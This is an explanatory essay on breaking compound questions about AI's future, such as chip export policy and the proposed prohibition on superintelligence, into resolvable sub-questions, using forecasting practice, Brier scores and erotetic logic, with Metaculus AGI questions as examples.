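# How to split compound questions about the future of AI into parts that can be answered and scored

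## What makes a question about AI compound, and what it takes to score an answer

A compound question is one whose answer depends on several different claims. Public questions about artificial intelligence (AI) are often compound because they tend to ask what a government or a company should do. Any answer depends on views about what matters, what the action would cause and when the important events will happen. Splitting a compound question means replacing it with sub-questions, which are smaller questions whose answers help to settle the larger one. A forecaster can score the answers to some sub-questions once the outcome is known, but others will never have an outcome to score against.

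American policy on AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, is a good example. In May 2026 American Compass (2026), a think tank that supports a ban, and the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether the United States should sell these chips to China or prohibit the sale. The question's argument for selling was that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market and the country would gain a strategic advantage. Its argument for a ban was that the United States should keep the biggest possible lead in chips, and that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. A follow-up question offered the option of selling only chips a year or two behind the best. Over the two questions, 58% of respondents wanted no sales, 33% would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9% would sell the most advanced.

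US policy on chip exports remains unsettled. The Biden administration began requiring export licences for advanced chips in 2022, and President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that by November 2026 lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports.

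People who give the same answer to the question can have different reasons for it. Of the respondents who wanted a full ban, 44% told YouGov that the best argument was the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime. The rest split almost evenly among China's record of taking foreign companies' technology, the need for the largest possible lead in a race, and the view that none of these arguments was good.

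### Three reasons to disagree about the same policy

Two people who agree on what chip sales would do, and when, can still disagree about whether to allow them because they care about different things. Senator Tim Scott opened a December 2026 hearing on chip exports by saying "Nothing is more important than national security" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Somebody who gives more weight to trade, or to calm relations with China, could accept all of Scott's facts and still vote to sell. Many Americans seem to care about both security and cooperation. In the American Compass poll, even respondents who took the hostile view of China on all three test questions preferred a Trump–Xi deal on economic cooperation to a hard line, by 55% to 24%. Asking people to choose between "sell" and "prohibit" does not measure how much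 of one goal they would give up for the other.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, are closer on values than their positions suggest. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that America must win the global AI competition. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic (2026), Amodei said his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. The two men disagree about the effect of selling American chips to China. Amodei bases his argument on the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers put more computing power and data into them. He argues that China can make only a limited number of chips, so without American ones it cannot build stronger models than the United States. Huang argues that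 the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. In remarks for a House interview, reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he added that restrictions could give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. Both men have a commercial stake in the answer, which is a reason to want independent evidence for their causal claims.

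The two claims can also both be true. A ban might hold back Chinese models for several years and leave China with a stronger chip industry after ten. Which effect matters more then depends on when transformative AI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) called the debate over timelines fundamental to chip policy. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, it argued, export controls could keep China from deploying it at scale and give the United States a strategic advantage, but the case looks different if it takes a decade or more. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, AI that would substantially surpass humans in all cognitive tasks. A delay of a few years matters a great deal if American firms reach superintelligence in the meantime, and much less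 if nobody is close. The commentary favours looser controls on the grounds that AI progress had reached a plateau. The rest of 2026 did not bear that out, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on it.

### Normative, causal and temporal content

The chip dispute contains three kinds of content. Normative content is about what is good or what someone should do, as in "society owes support to workers whom AI replaces". Causal content is about how an action changes an outcome from what it would have been otherwise, as in "a tax on AI would slow the loss of office jobs". Temporal content is about when an event will happen, or whether it will happen by some date, as in "AI will do most office work before 2035".

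*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers a finer classification. It uses language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series on science and technology, into five types of premise: evaluations, causal claims, forecasts, facts about the present, and definitions. Evaluations correspond to normative content. Forecasts overlap with temporal content, though a forecast can be more about what will happen than when. Most facts about the present can be looked up. Definitions cause more trouble, because two people who mean different things by "superintelligence" can appear to disagree about when it will arrive even though they don't.

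One of their comparisons is between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on AI and work. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread or concentrate and whether displacement will correct itself without policy, which are causal questions. They also disagree about whether the transition is desirable on balance and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action, which are evaluative questions. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, by contrast, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Their dispute about the risk of it is largely about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether the world could recover from a failure.

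Across all the opposing pairs on existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements (those that don't follow from another disagreement) were about causal claims, 26% were about forecasts and 11% were about evaluations. Values played a larger part in the debate over AI companions. The speakers were podcast guests, many with technical arguments to make, so these proportions may not hold for voters or senators. It is still worth looking deliberately for the normative part of a question, because the speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts.

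Koçak and colleagues write that forecasts can change as evidence accumulates and research can narrow causal disputes, while disputes over values need reframing or negotiation. Some proposals combine all three in a single word. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres "until" Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. To support that, a person needs a view on which dangers are bad enough to justify a halt, whether a halt would reduce them, and how long Congress would take.

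### What scoring requires

Scoring an answer means comparing it with what happened. This requires a date, a public fact that settles the question, and a fixed set of possible answers, exactly one of which will turn out to be correct. "Would chip sales be good for America?" has none of these. "Will a US federal rule in force on 31 December 2027 allow companies to apply for licences to sell H200 chips to customers in China?" can be scored because the answer is yes or no, the date is fixed, and anyone can read the rule.

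Forecasters call the written test that settles such a question its resolution criteria. A question is resolvable if its criteria will give it a single answer, based on public evidence, by a stated date. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting platform, tell question writers to define their terms, to name authoritative sources that will still exist when the question closes, and to say what happens if a source stops publishing. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. It also applies the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. One of Metaculus' examples of a question that has trouble passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even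 a clairvoyant would not know what counts as a goal, or as supplying one. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, guidance from a forecasting company, recommends naming the document or announcement that would prove the event.

Of the three kinds of content, temporal claims fit this standard best, although a forecaster who says "not before 2040" has to wait until 2040 for a final score. Causal claims fit it only in part, because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If Congress bans chip sales, we will see how China's AI industry does under the ban but not how it would have done without one. Normative claims do not fit at all. A forecast of the share of Americans who will favour a complete ban in a May 2028 poll could be scored, but it would not settle whether a ban is right.

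### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for forecasts in the form of probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge or to play the system. In its common modern form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *x* (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over *n* questions:

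Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

A lower Brier score is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time would score 1. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, both "rain" and "no rain", so its worst score is 2 and a 70% forecast that comes true scores 0.18. Anyone comparing scores from different studies has to check which version each one uses.

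Squaring the error removes the reason to hedge. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports a probability *q*, her expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², where lower is better. This is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. Underconfidence hurts scores in practice too. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, an interview with two of the research organisation's successful forecasters, Chris Adams recalls sometimes holding the right view but giving it too low a probability, which hurt his Brier score.

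A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier's paper gives ten sample forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the occasions. The forecasts score about 0.10 in the modern form, while a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The sample forecasts did better because they distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. When Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts this way, it rained after only about half of those that put the chance of rain at 80% or more, so the forecasters were overconfident when they gave high probabilities. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain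 every day is well calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because an event forecast at 70% may or may not happen. Telling a forecaster whose 70% is right from one who should have said 60% takes many settled questions. Weather forecasters collect that many in months. Questions about the arrival of superintelligence are few and slow to close, so people who want to test AI forecasts have a strong reason to look for smaller questions that settle sooner.

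### Three ways of splitting

Two of the ways to split a question use conditional probability. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A if B happens. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. If there is a 40% chance that Congress bans chip sales, and a 10% chance that Congress bans them and Huawei doubles its output, then the chance that Huawei doubles its output given a ban is 10% / 40% = 25%.

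A forecaster can split a question into a product of steps. Joseph Matveyenko, the other forecaster in the RAND interview, gives the classic exercise of working out how many piano tuners a city needs from the demand for tuning and the amount of work one tuner can do. Estimating a quantity or a probability as the product of several estimated parts is called multiplicative decomposition. For probabilities the rule is

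P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress has a 60% chance of passing a ban, that enforcement would then have a 50% chance of stopping most smuggling, and that Chinese factories would then have a 50% chance of failing to fill the gap. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%. Even careful forecasters can go wrong here, because they must estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to do in one's head. They can also mistake 15% for the total chance of a Chinese chip shortage, which is higher if a shortage could come about in another way.

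Conditional branches work differently. The forecaster lists situations that exclude one another and cover every possibility, answers the question within each, and weights the answers by how likely each situation is:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman approach AI strategy by asking whether progress will accelerate toward superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the technological frontier or concentrating on spreading the technology, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If each question has two answers, there are eight branches. In the branch where superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing to the frontier, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls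 "to the limits of enforceability", Brookings notes. Other branches may call for something else. Two branches can also represent acting and not acting, but the difference between their forecasts may not be the effect of the action. For example, Congress may be more likely to ban sales when China is already catching up. A forecast of Chinese success given a ban would then be high even if the ban did nothing to cause that success.

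Sub-questions can also be informative without covering the whole question. Metaculus recommends using them this way when a question fails the clairvoyance test. In place of "Will the US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its place as the leading reserve currency, and whether federal debt held by the public will pass 200% of national output. Each of these is resolvable, or close to it. No formula turns the three answers into a probability of decline, and someone could know all three and still be unsure whether the US had declined. The large question is called the ultimate question. The difficulty is choosing the sub-questions that would tell a person most about it, which forecasters measure as value of information.

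Each of the next nine sections covers one case in which people split a compound question or tested whether splitting helps. The first is the call to prohibit superintelligence.

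## The call to prohibit superintelligence, analysed with the logic of questions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls in one sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatures, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). A paragraph of context describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and adds that many leading companies aim to build it in the coming decade.

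*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mixture of signatories, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures. The signatories' comments show that they did not all mean the same thing by signing. Bengio wrote about what scientists must do to advance toward superintelligence safely. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

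Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collected the main objections and replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, thought the statement counterproductive and said people would find it less pleasant to sign once somebody explained how the ban would work. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, agreed. Mowshowitz understood both men to believe that enforcing a ban would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out the plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that reformers called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Mindplex's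 *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* called the proposed ban "potentially dangerous".

The campaign has continued. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words on the institute's behalf but wanted practical solutions. Turning the statement into a question and looking at what would count as an answer helps show what the two sides disagree about.

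### Direct answers and presuppositions

Erotetic logic is the logic of questions. One of its founding ideas comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, quoted in Wiśniewski's *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction* (2004): "Knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question."

The American logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel wrote one of the standard books on the logic of questions in 1976. They defined a direct answer as a statement that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*. A direct answer can be false, but it must give exactly the information the questioner wanted. Wisniewski, in *Semantics of Questions*, gives the example of someone who wants to know everybody who likes Mary. "John likes Mary" gives the questioner too little information, since there may be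 others, but "Only John likes Mary" is a direct answer.

Belnap and Steel say that a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. Logicians call a reply that denies a presupposition a corrective answer, and most of them do not count it as a direct answer. An old trick in argument, the fallacy of many questions, also relies on presuppositions. Hamblin discussed it in his 1970 book *Fallacies*, and the usual example is "Have you stopped beating your spouse?" Pilgram and Polcar (2007) explain in *Questioning the fallacy of many questions* that a person who answers either yes or no admits to the beating.

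"When should governments lift the ban on superintelligence?" works in the same way. One person may reply "when scientists agree that it is safe" and another "after a referendum", and both have granted that there should be a ban. An opponent can only give a corrective answer. A fairer version offers three direct answers:

- Governments should leave the development of superintelligence legal.
- Governments should prohibit it and lift the ban once both conditions hold.
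- Governments should prohibit it for good.

I will call this the policy question. It presupposes that one of the three answers is right, so a person who would lift the ban once there is scientific consensus, whatever the public thinks, has to reject that presupposition.

A signature on the 2025 statement is what Wiśniewski (2001), in *Questions and Inferences*, would call a partial answer to the policy question, rather than a direct one. A partial answer is true exactly when the true direct answer is on some shorter list. Here the list contains the two kinds of ban, because the words "not lifted before" set a minimum that a permanent ban also satisfies. This partly explains how Bengio and Moore could sign the same sentence. The 30% of Americans who think superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence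 ban*, could sign it too.

Small changes of wording matter for the same reason. In March 2026 a coalition that included trade unions and Christian groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces its text. The declaration repeats the 2025 statement's demand, but its ban lasts "until" the conditions hold, which in ordinary English suggests that the ban then ends. It also requires scientists to agree that development "can" be done safely, while the 2025 statement requires them to agree that it "will" be. A scientist who is sure that a safe method exists, but doubts that every company would use it, could accept the 2026 wording but not the 2025 wording.

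### When one question follows from another

Andrzej Wiśniewski, a Polish logician, starts from the observation that people arrive at questions by reasoning from their beliefs and from other questions. His inferential erotetic logic provides tests for whether that reasoning is valid. For a question Q, dQ is the set of its direct answers. For a set of statements X, X ⊨ A means that if everything in X is true, A must be true. X ||= Y means that if everything in X is true, at least one statement in the set Y must be true, though X may not determine which one. For example, if "The ban will be temporary or permanent" is true, then "The ban will be temporary" or "The ban will be permanent" must be true, but the original statement doesn't determine which.

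Evocation is the relation between a set of statements and a question that arises from them. X evokes Q if and only if

(i) X ||= dQ, and
(ii) for every A in dQ, X ⊭ A.

A set of statements evokes a question when, if the statements are true, the question must have a true direct answer, but the statements don't settle which answer that is. For example, the statement "Several companies aim to build superintelligence by the end of 2035" evokes the question "Will one of them succeed by then?", because the answer must be yes or no and the companies' aims don't settle which.

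Evocation is an easy test to pass. A yes-or-no question always has a true answer, so the companies' aims also evoke "Will it rain in Geneva tomorrow?" Wiśniewski therefore defines a stricter relation, generation, which requires that the question would not be guaranteed a true answer without the statements. This rules out every yes-or-no question.

Erotetic implication connects a question to a sub-question, and it is the more useful relation for splitting. Q implies Q₁ on the basis of X if and only if

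(i) for every A in dQ, X ∪ {A} ||= dQ₁, and
(ii) for every B in dQ₁, there is a non-empty proper subset Y of dQ such that X ∪ {B} ||= Y.

A proper subset leaves out at least one member of the original set. Condition (i), the soundness condition, means that if the main question has a true direct answer and the premises in X are true, the sub-question also has a true direct answer. Condition (ii), the narrowing condition, means that for every answer to the sub-question, if that answer and the premises are true, then a shorter list of answers to the main question contains a true one.

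In one of Wiśniewski's examples, a man called Andrew has left for Paris, London or Moscow. If he left in the morning, he went to Paris or London, and if he left in the evening, he went to Moscow. He must have left at one of those times. The question "Did Andrew leave in the morning or in the evening?" then follows from "Where did Andrew go?" The answer "evening" settles the destination, and "morning" rules out Moscow.

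Every possible answer to a subquestion has to help answer the main question, and many natural subquestions fail this condition. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot", an incident serious enough to alarm them. Suppose a politician believes that another warning shot would justify a ban, and has no view about what to do without one. For her, "Will there be another warning shot by 2028?" does not follow from "Should we ban superintelligence?", because only a yes would help her decide.

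### Trees of questions

One sub-question rarely settles a main question, so Wiśniewski chains sub-questions together. He later called the aim the erotetic decomposition principle. Under this principle, a person should replace the main question with sub-questions that each depend on the earlier questions and answers, chosen so that resolving them resolves the main question.

An erotetic search scenario is a tree that splits a main question into smaller ones. Every path starts with the main question and ends in a direct answer to it. A question can be added to a path only if an earlier question and the statements already on that path together imply it. Wherever someone has to find the answer to a question, the tree has a branch for each direct answer, so its builder must plan for unexpected results. The starting premises may not include a direct answer to the main question.

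Wiśniewski's Golden Path Theorem states that if the premises of such a tree are true and the main question has a true direct answer, at least one path contains only true statements and ends in a true answer. If a premise is false, a person can answer every sub-question correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Another way to split a question is to fix a list of sub-questions in advance and answer all of them. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski (2001), in *Reducibility of Questions to Sets of Questions*, call the main question reducible to the list if three conditions hold. First, the main question has a true direct answer exactly when every question on the list has one. Second, any full set of answers to the list entails an answer to the main question. Third, no question on the list has more direct answers than the main question, so the parts are no more complicated than the whole.

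A question is safe if it must have a true direct answer, and risky if it might not. Their results show that a question is safe if and only if it reduces to a set of yes-or-no questions that it implies. The policy question is risky, because all three of its answers could be wrong. A risky question does not reduce to yes-or-no questions on its own, but it does if we add its presuppositions as premises, as long as these guarantee that it has a true answer without settling which answer is true.

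The method in the proof is to list the direct answers, leave one out, and turn each of the others into a yes-or-no question. The policy question becomes "Should governments prohibit superintelligence for good?" and "Should governments prohibit it and lift the ban once both conditions hold?" A yes to either is a direct answer to the policy question. If both answers are no, and one of the three options is right, governments should leave development legal.

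Both questions still contain the word "should". The recipe rearranges the original answers, so it cannot turn a question about values into one about facts.

Leśniewski and Wiśniewski also reduce questions to atomic ones, which concern simple facts such as whether a named thing has a certain property. When the answers contain words like "all" or "some", this requires the extra assumption that whenever something has a property, some named thing has it. The statement's safety condition is a general claim about systems that nobody has yet built or named. Tests of today's models can make that claim more believable, but they don't entail it.

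### A tree for the prohibition

All the signatories accept that governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence at least until both conditions hold. I will call this claim *s*, and write ?*s* for the question whether it is true. An obvious factual question to ask about it is this one:

*r*: If no government prohibits it, will a developer build superintelligence by the end of 2035, before scientists broadly agree that it is controllable?

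The date comes from the "coming decade" in the statement's context paragraph. Although *r* seems relevant, ?*s* does not imply ?*r*. The soundness condition holds because the answer to *r* is yes or no in any case. The narrowing condition fails because ?*s* has only two direct answers, so ruling one out would settle the question, and neither a yes nor a no to *r* entails anything about what governments should do. This is the philosopher David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", applied to questions.

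A value premise closes the gap. Here is one that many signatories might accept:

*V*: Governments should prohibit superintelligence, at least until both conditions hold, if and only if (*r*) a developer would otherwise build it by the end of 2035 without scientific consensus and (*e*) a prohibition would prevent this.

In symbols, *s* ≡ (*r* ∧ *e*). Given *V*, ?*s* implies the question whether *r* and *e* are both true. Reaching ?*r* takes one more step, because a yes to *r* leaves open whether both are true. Wiśniewski inserts a question with four direct answers: both are true, only *r* is, only *e* is, or neither is. Either answer to ?*r* rules out two of the four, so this intermediate question implies ?*r*, and likewise ?*e*.

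If ?*s* is about a law that officials would enforce, it also presupposes agreed tests for "superintelligence" and "safely and controllably". Call this presupposition *t*. Wiśniewski's model for such cases is "Did John meet Mary and talk to her?", where it makes sense to ask first whether they met. If we treat ?*s* the same way, it has three direct answers: there are no agreed tests, there are tests and governments should prohibit superintelligence, or there are tests and they should not. In symbols, this is ?{¬*t*, *t* ∧ *s*, *t* ∧ ¬*s*}. Together with *V*, it gives the following tree.

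```
Should governments prohibit superintelligence at least until
both conditions hold?
|
+-- t: Do "superintelligence" and "safely and controllably"
       have agreed tests?
    |
    +-- No:  the question has no yes-or-no answer yet
    |
    +-- Yes: r: With no prohibition, will a developer build it by
             the end of 2035, before scientists agree it is
             controllable?
             |
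             +-- No:  no prohibition
             |
             +-- Yes: e: Would a prohibition prevent this?
                      |
                      +-- No:  no prohibition
                      |
                      +-- Yes: prohibition
```

The answer to *t* is currently no. The statement's context paragraph uses the phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks", but Hardin's press release for the same statement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everybody at two-thirds of tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's. The signatories also have different standards of safety. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", while thezvi would accept a very low but nonzero risk. Deciding how low the risk must be is a value judgement, so even the test for "safe" has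 a normative part.

The statement gives no test for public buy-in either. The institute released it with a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because someone could want both a race and regulation.

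A supporter of the ban has two good responses to the missing tests. One is to supply a test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft agreement that would put the prohibition into practice through a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors could check this by tracking AI chips. But the threshold is not a test for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they estimate that the existing model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. Someone could therefore support a ban on superintelligence but oppose a limit that would also rule out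 training models like DeepSeek-R1.

The other response, Tegmark's, is that people can rightly demand a ban before anyone has defined its terms. If ?*s* is about what governments should aim for, rather than the text of a law, it does not presuppose agreed tests, and the tree can start at *r*. I think Tegmark is right about the aim, and the child labour example is fair. But the terms would still have to be defined before anybody could score a forecast of *r*, because scoring depends on written resolution criteria.

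The answer to *r* depends mainly on when superintelligence will arrive. Hardin reports that leading experts expect it in less than ten years, while Krishnan doubts that even human-level AI is coming soon. Under *V*, anyone who is sure that the answer to *r* is no must oppose the ban. Mowshowitz, however, argued that if superintelligence is far away, a reasonable ban would not stop much AI development in the next few years, so sceptics have little to fear from it. His argument replaces *V* with the premise that a ban that does almost no harm is acceptable even if nobody needs it yet.

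The answer to *e* depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is why the agreement they propose has to be global. Estimating the effect of such a policy is a separate problem.

### Changing the value premise

Ball could accept *r* and *e* and still reject the ban, because he has a different value premise. Let *g* be the claim that enforcing a ban would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. From Mowshowitz's account, Ball's premise seems to be something like *s* ≡ (*r* ∧ *e* ∧ ¬*g*). This premise adds a fourth factual question to the tree, whether *g* is true. Under *V* that question does not belong in the tree, since neither answer would change the conclusion.

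Two disputes about *g* are therefore easy to confuse. The first is whether a ban would need such an organisation, a causal question that evidence bears on. Some of Ball's critics noted that governments have banned other technologies without centralising power. The second is whether the need for such an organisation would be a decisive reason against a ban, on which *V* and Ball's premise disagree. Scher and colleagues take a position between *V* and Ball's premise. They concede that their agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, along with costs to industry and the loss of useful AI, but they think a race to superintelligence is worse. Their premise has to include a comparison of these harms, which neither formula contains.

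Moore's premise is that creating superintelligent machines is immoral whatever the consequences. If so, *s* follows directly, and no factual question about dates or enforcement is relevant. Inferential erotetic logic shows which factual questions each person is committed to caring about, but it gives no reason to prefer Moore's premise to Ball's or to *V*.

People seldom state a value premise fully enough for the tree to work. A signatory may say that a ban is right if *r* and *e* are true, without saying whether it would still be right if it failed to prevent anything, perhaps as a signal to other countries. If the answer to *e* is then no, that branch of the tree leaves ?*s* open. She has to say which factual answers would count against her view before any of them can.

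### Two other accounts of questions

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka described inquiry as a game between an Inquirer and a source of information, which he called Nature or the Oracle. At each turn the Inquirer either draws a conclusion from what she already knows or asks the source a question. She may ask a question only after establishing its presuppositions, so she would have to establish *t* before asking about a law, and she could never commit the fallacy of many questions. Questions in Hintikka's model bring in information but do not serve as premises. Wiśniewski objects that the model therefore cannot represent how one question leads to another, which splitting a compound question requires.

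Inquisitive semantics, a more recent theory of what questions mean, treats a question as the set of all pieces of information that would resolve it, including answers more detailed than the questioner needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a response to problems in earlier theories, one of which concerns conditional questions such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply "Ann isn't coming" makes the question irrelevant without resolving it, and the older theory that divides all possibilities into complete, non-overlapping answers cannot represent that difference. Many questions about a ban have this form. "If the United States prohibits superintelligence, will China build it?" becomes irrelevant if the United States never does. Cordes's *Asking and Answering* brings together several other approaches.

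### Relevance without probability or cost

Erotetic implication guarantees that a sub-question is relevant to the question just before it, but not always to the first question in a chain. For example, ?*s* implies the four-answer question of whether *s* is true and whether some unrelated claim is true, such as that it will rain in Geneva tomorrow, because each of the four answers settles *s*. That question in turn implies "Will it rain in Geneva tomorrow?", which has nothing to do with superintelligence. Wiśniewski notes that erotetic implication is not transitive, and he defines a narrower, analytic kind that blocks this chain because the sub-question's answers can use only material already in the answers to the main question.

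The definitions also don't cover how likely an answer is or how much work it takes to find. Asking about *e* before *r* gives an equally valid tree, but one order can be much better than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* has a 90% chance of being true and *e* has a 40% chance, and that the two are independent. A no to either question settles the matter. Someone who starts with *r* will also need to answer *e* 90% of the time, so she answers 1.9 questions on average, compared with 1.4 if she starts with *e*. But if *e* takes a year of research and *r* takes an afternoon, she should probably still start with *r*.

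Probability is the more serious omission, because most evidence about the future of AI makes an outcome more or less likely without ruling anything out. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could follow quickly once AI systems automate AI research, so a forecaster who cares about *r* would want to know whether AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. But neither answer would settle whether a developer will build superintelligence by 2035. The question fails the narrowing condition without a much too strong premise, such as that automated research always produces superintelligence within seven years. To use the question, the forecaster has to estimate how far each answer would move her probability of *r*.

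## The Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

The tree for the prohibition got stuck at its first branch because "superintelligence" has no agreed test. Forecasters had the same problem some years earlier with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Two questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid it by replacing the term with a list of tests and asking when a single system will pass all of them.

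Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, posted the first question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), in January 2020. Barnett (2020) added a harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that August. About 1,800 people have forecast on the first question and 1,900 on the second. Each median is a forecast of when somebody will show a single system passing that question's list of tests, though people often treat it as the crowd's view of when AGI will arrive.

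### Four tests for a weakly general system

Aguirre's question resolves when one system can do four things, all of which he took to be easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading pronouns, such as the Winogrande set or another on which people score 90% or more
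- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015–2020, working only from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be "unified", which rules out a bundle of four specialised programs. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or describe what it is doing in the game.

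Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed in March 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). He credited GPT-3 (2020) with the Winograd test, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test, which left only the game. He was generous to GPT-3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande in OpenAI's own tests, so if a model has passed the 90% threshold, it was a later one. GPT-4.5 fooled its judges in five-minute chats, but judges in later years of the Loebner contest had 25 minutes. Metaculus staff have said they read the silver-medal standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

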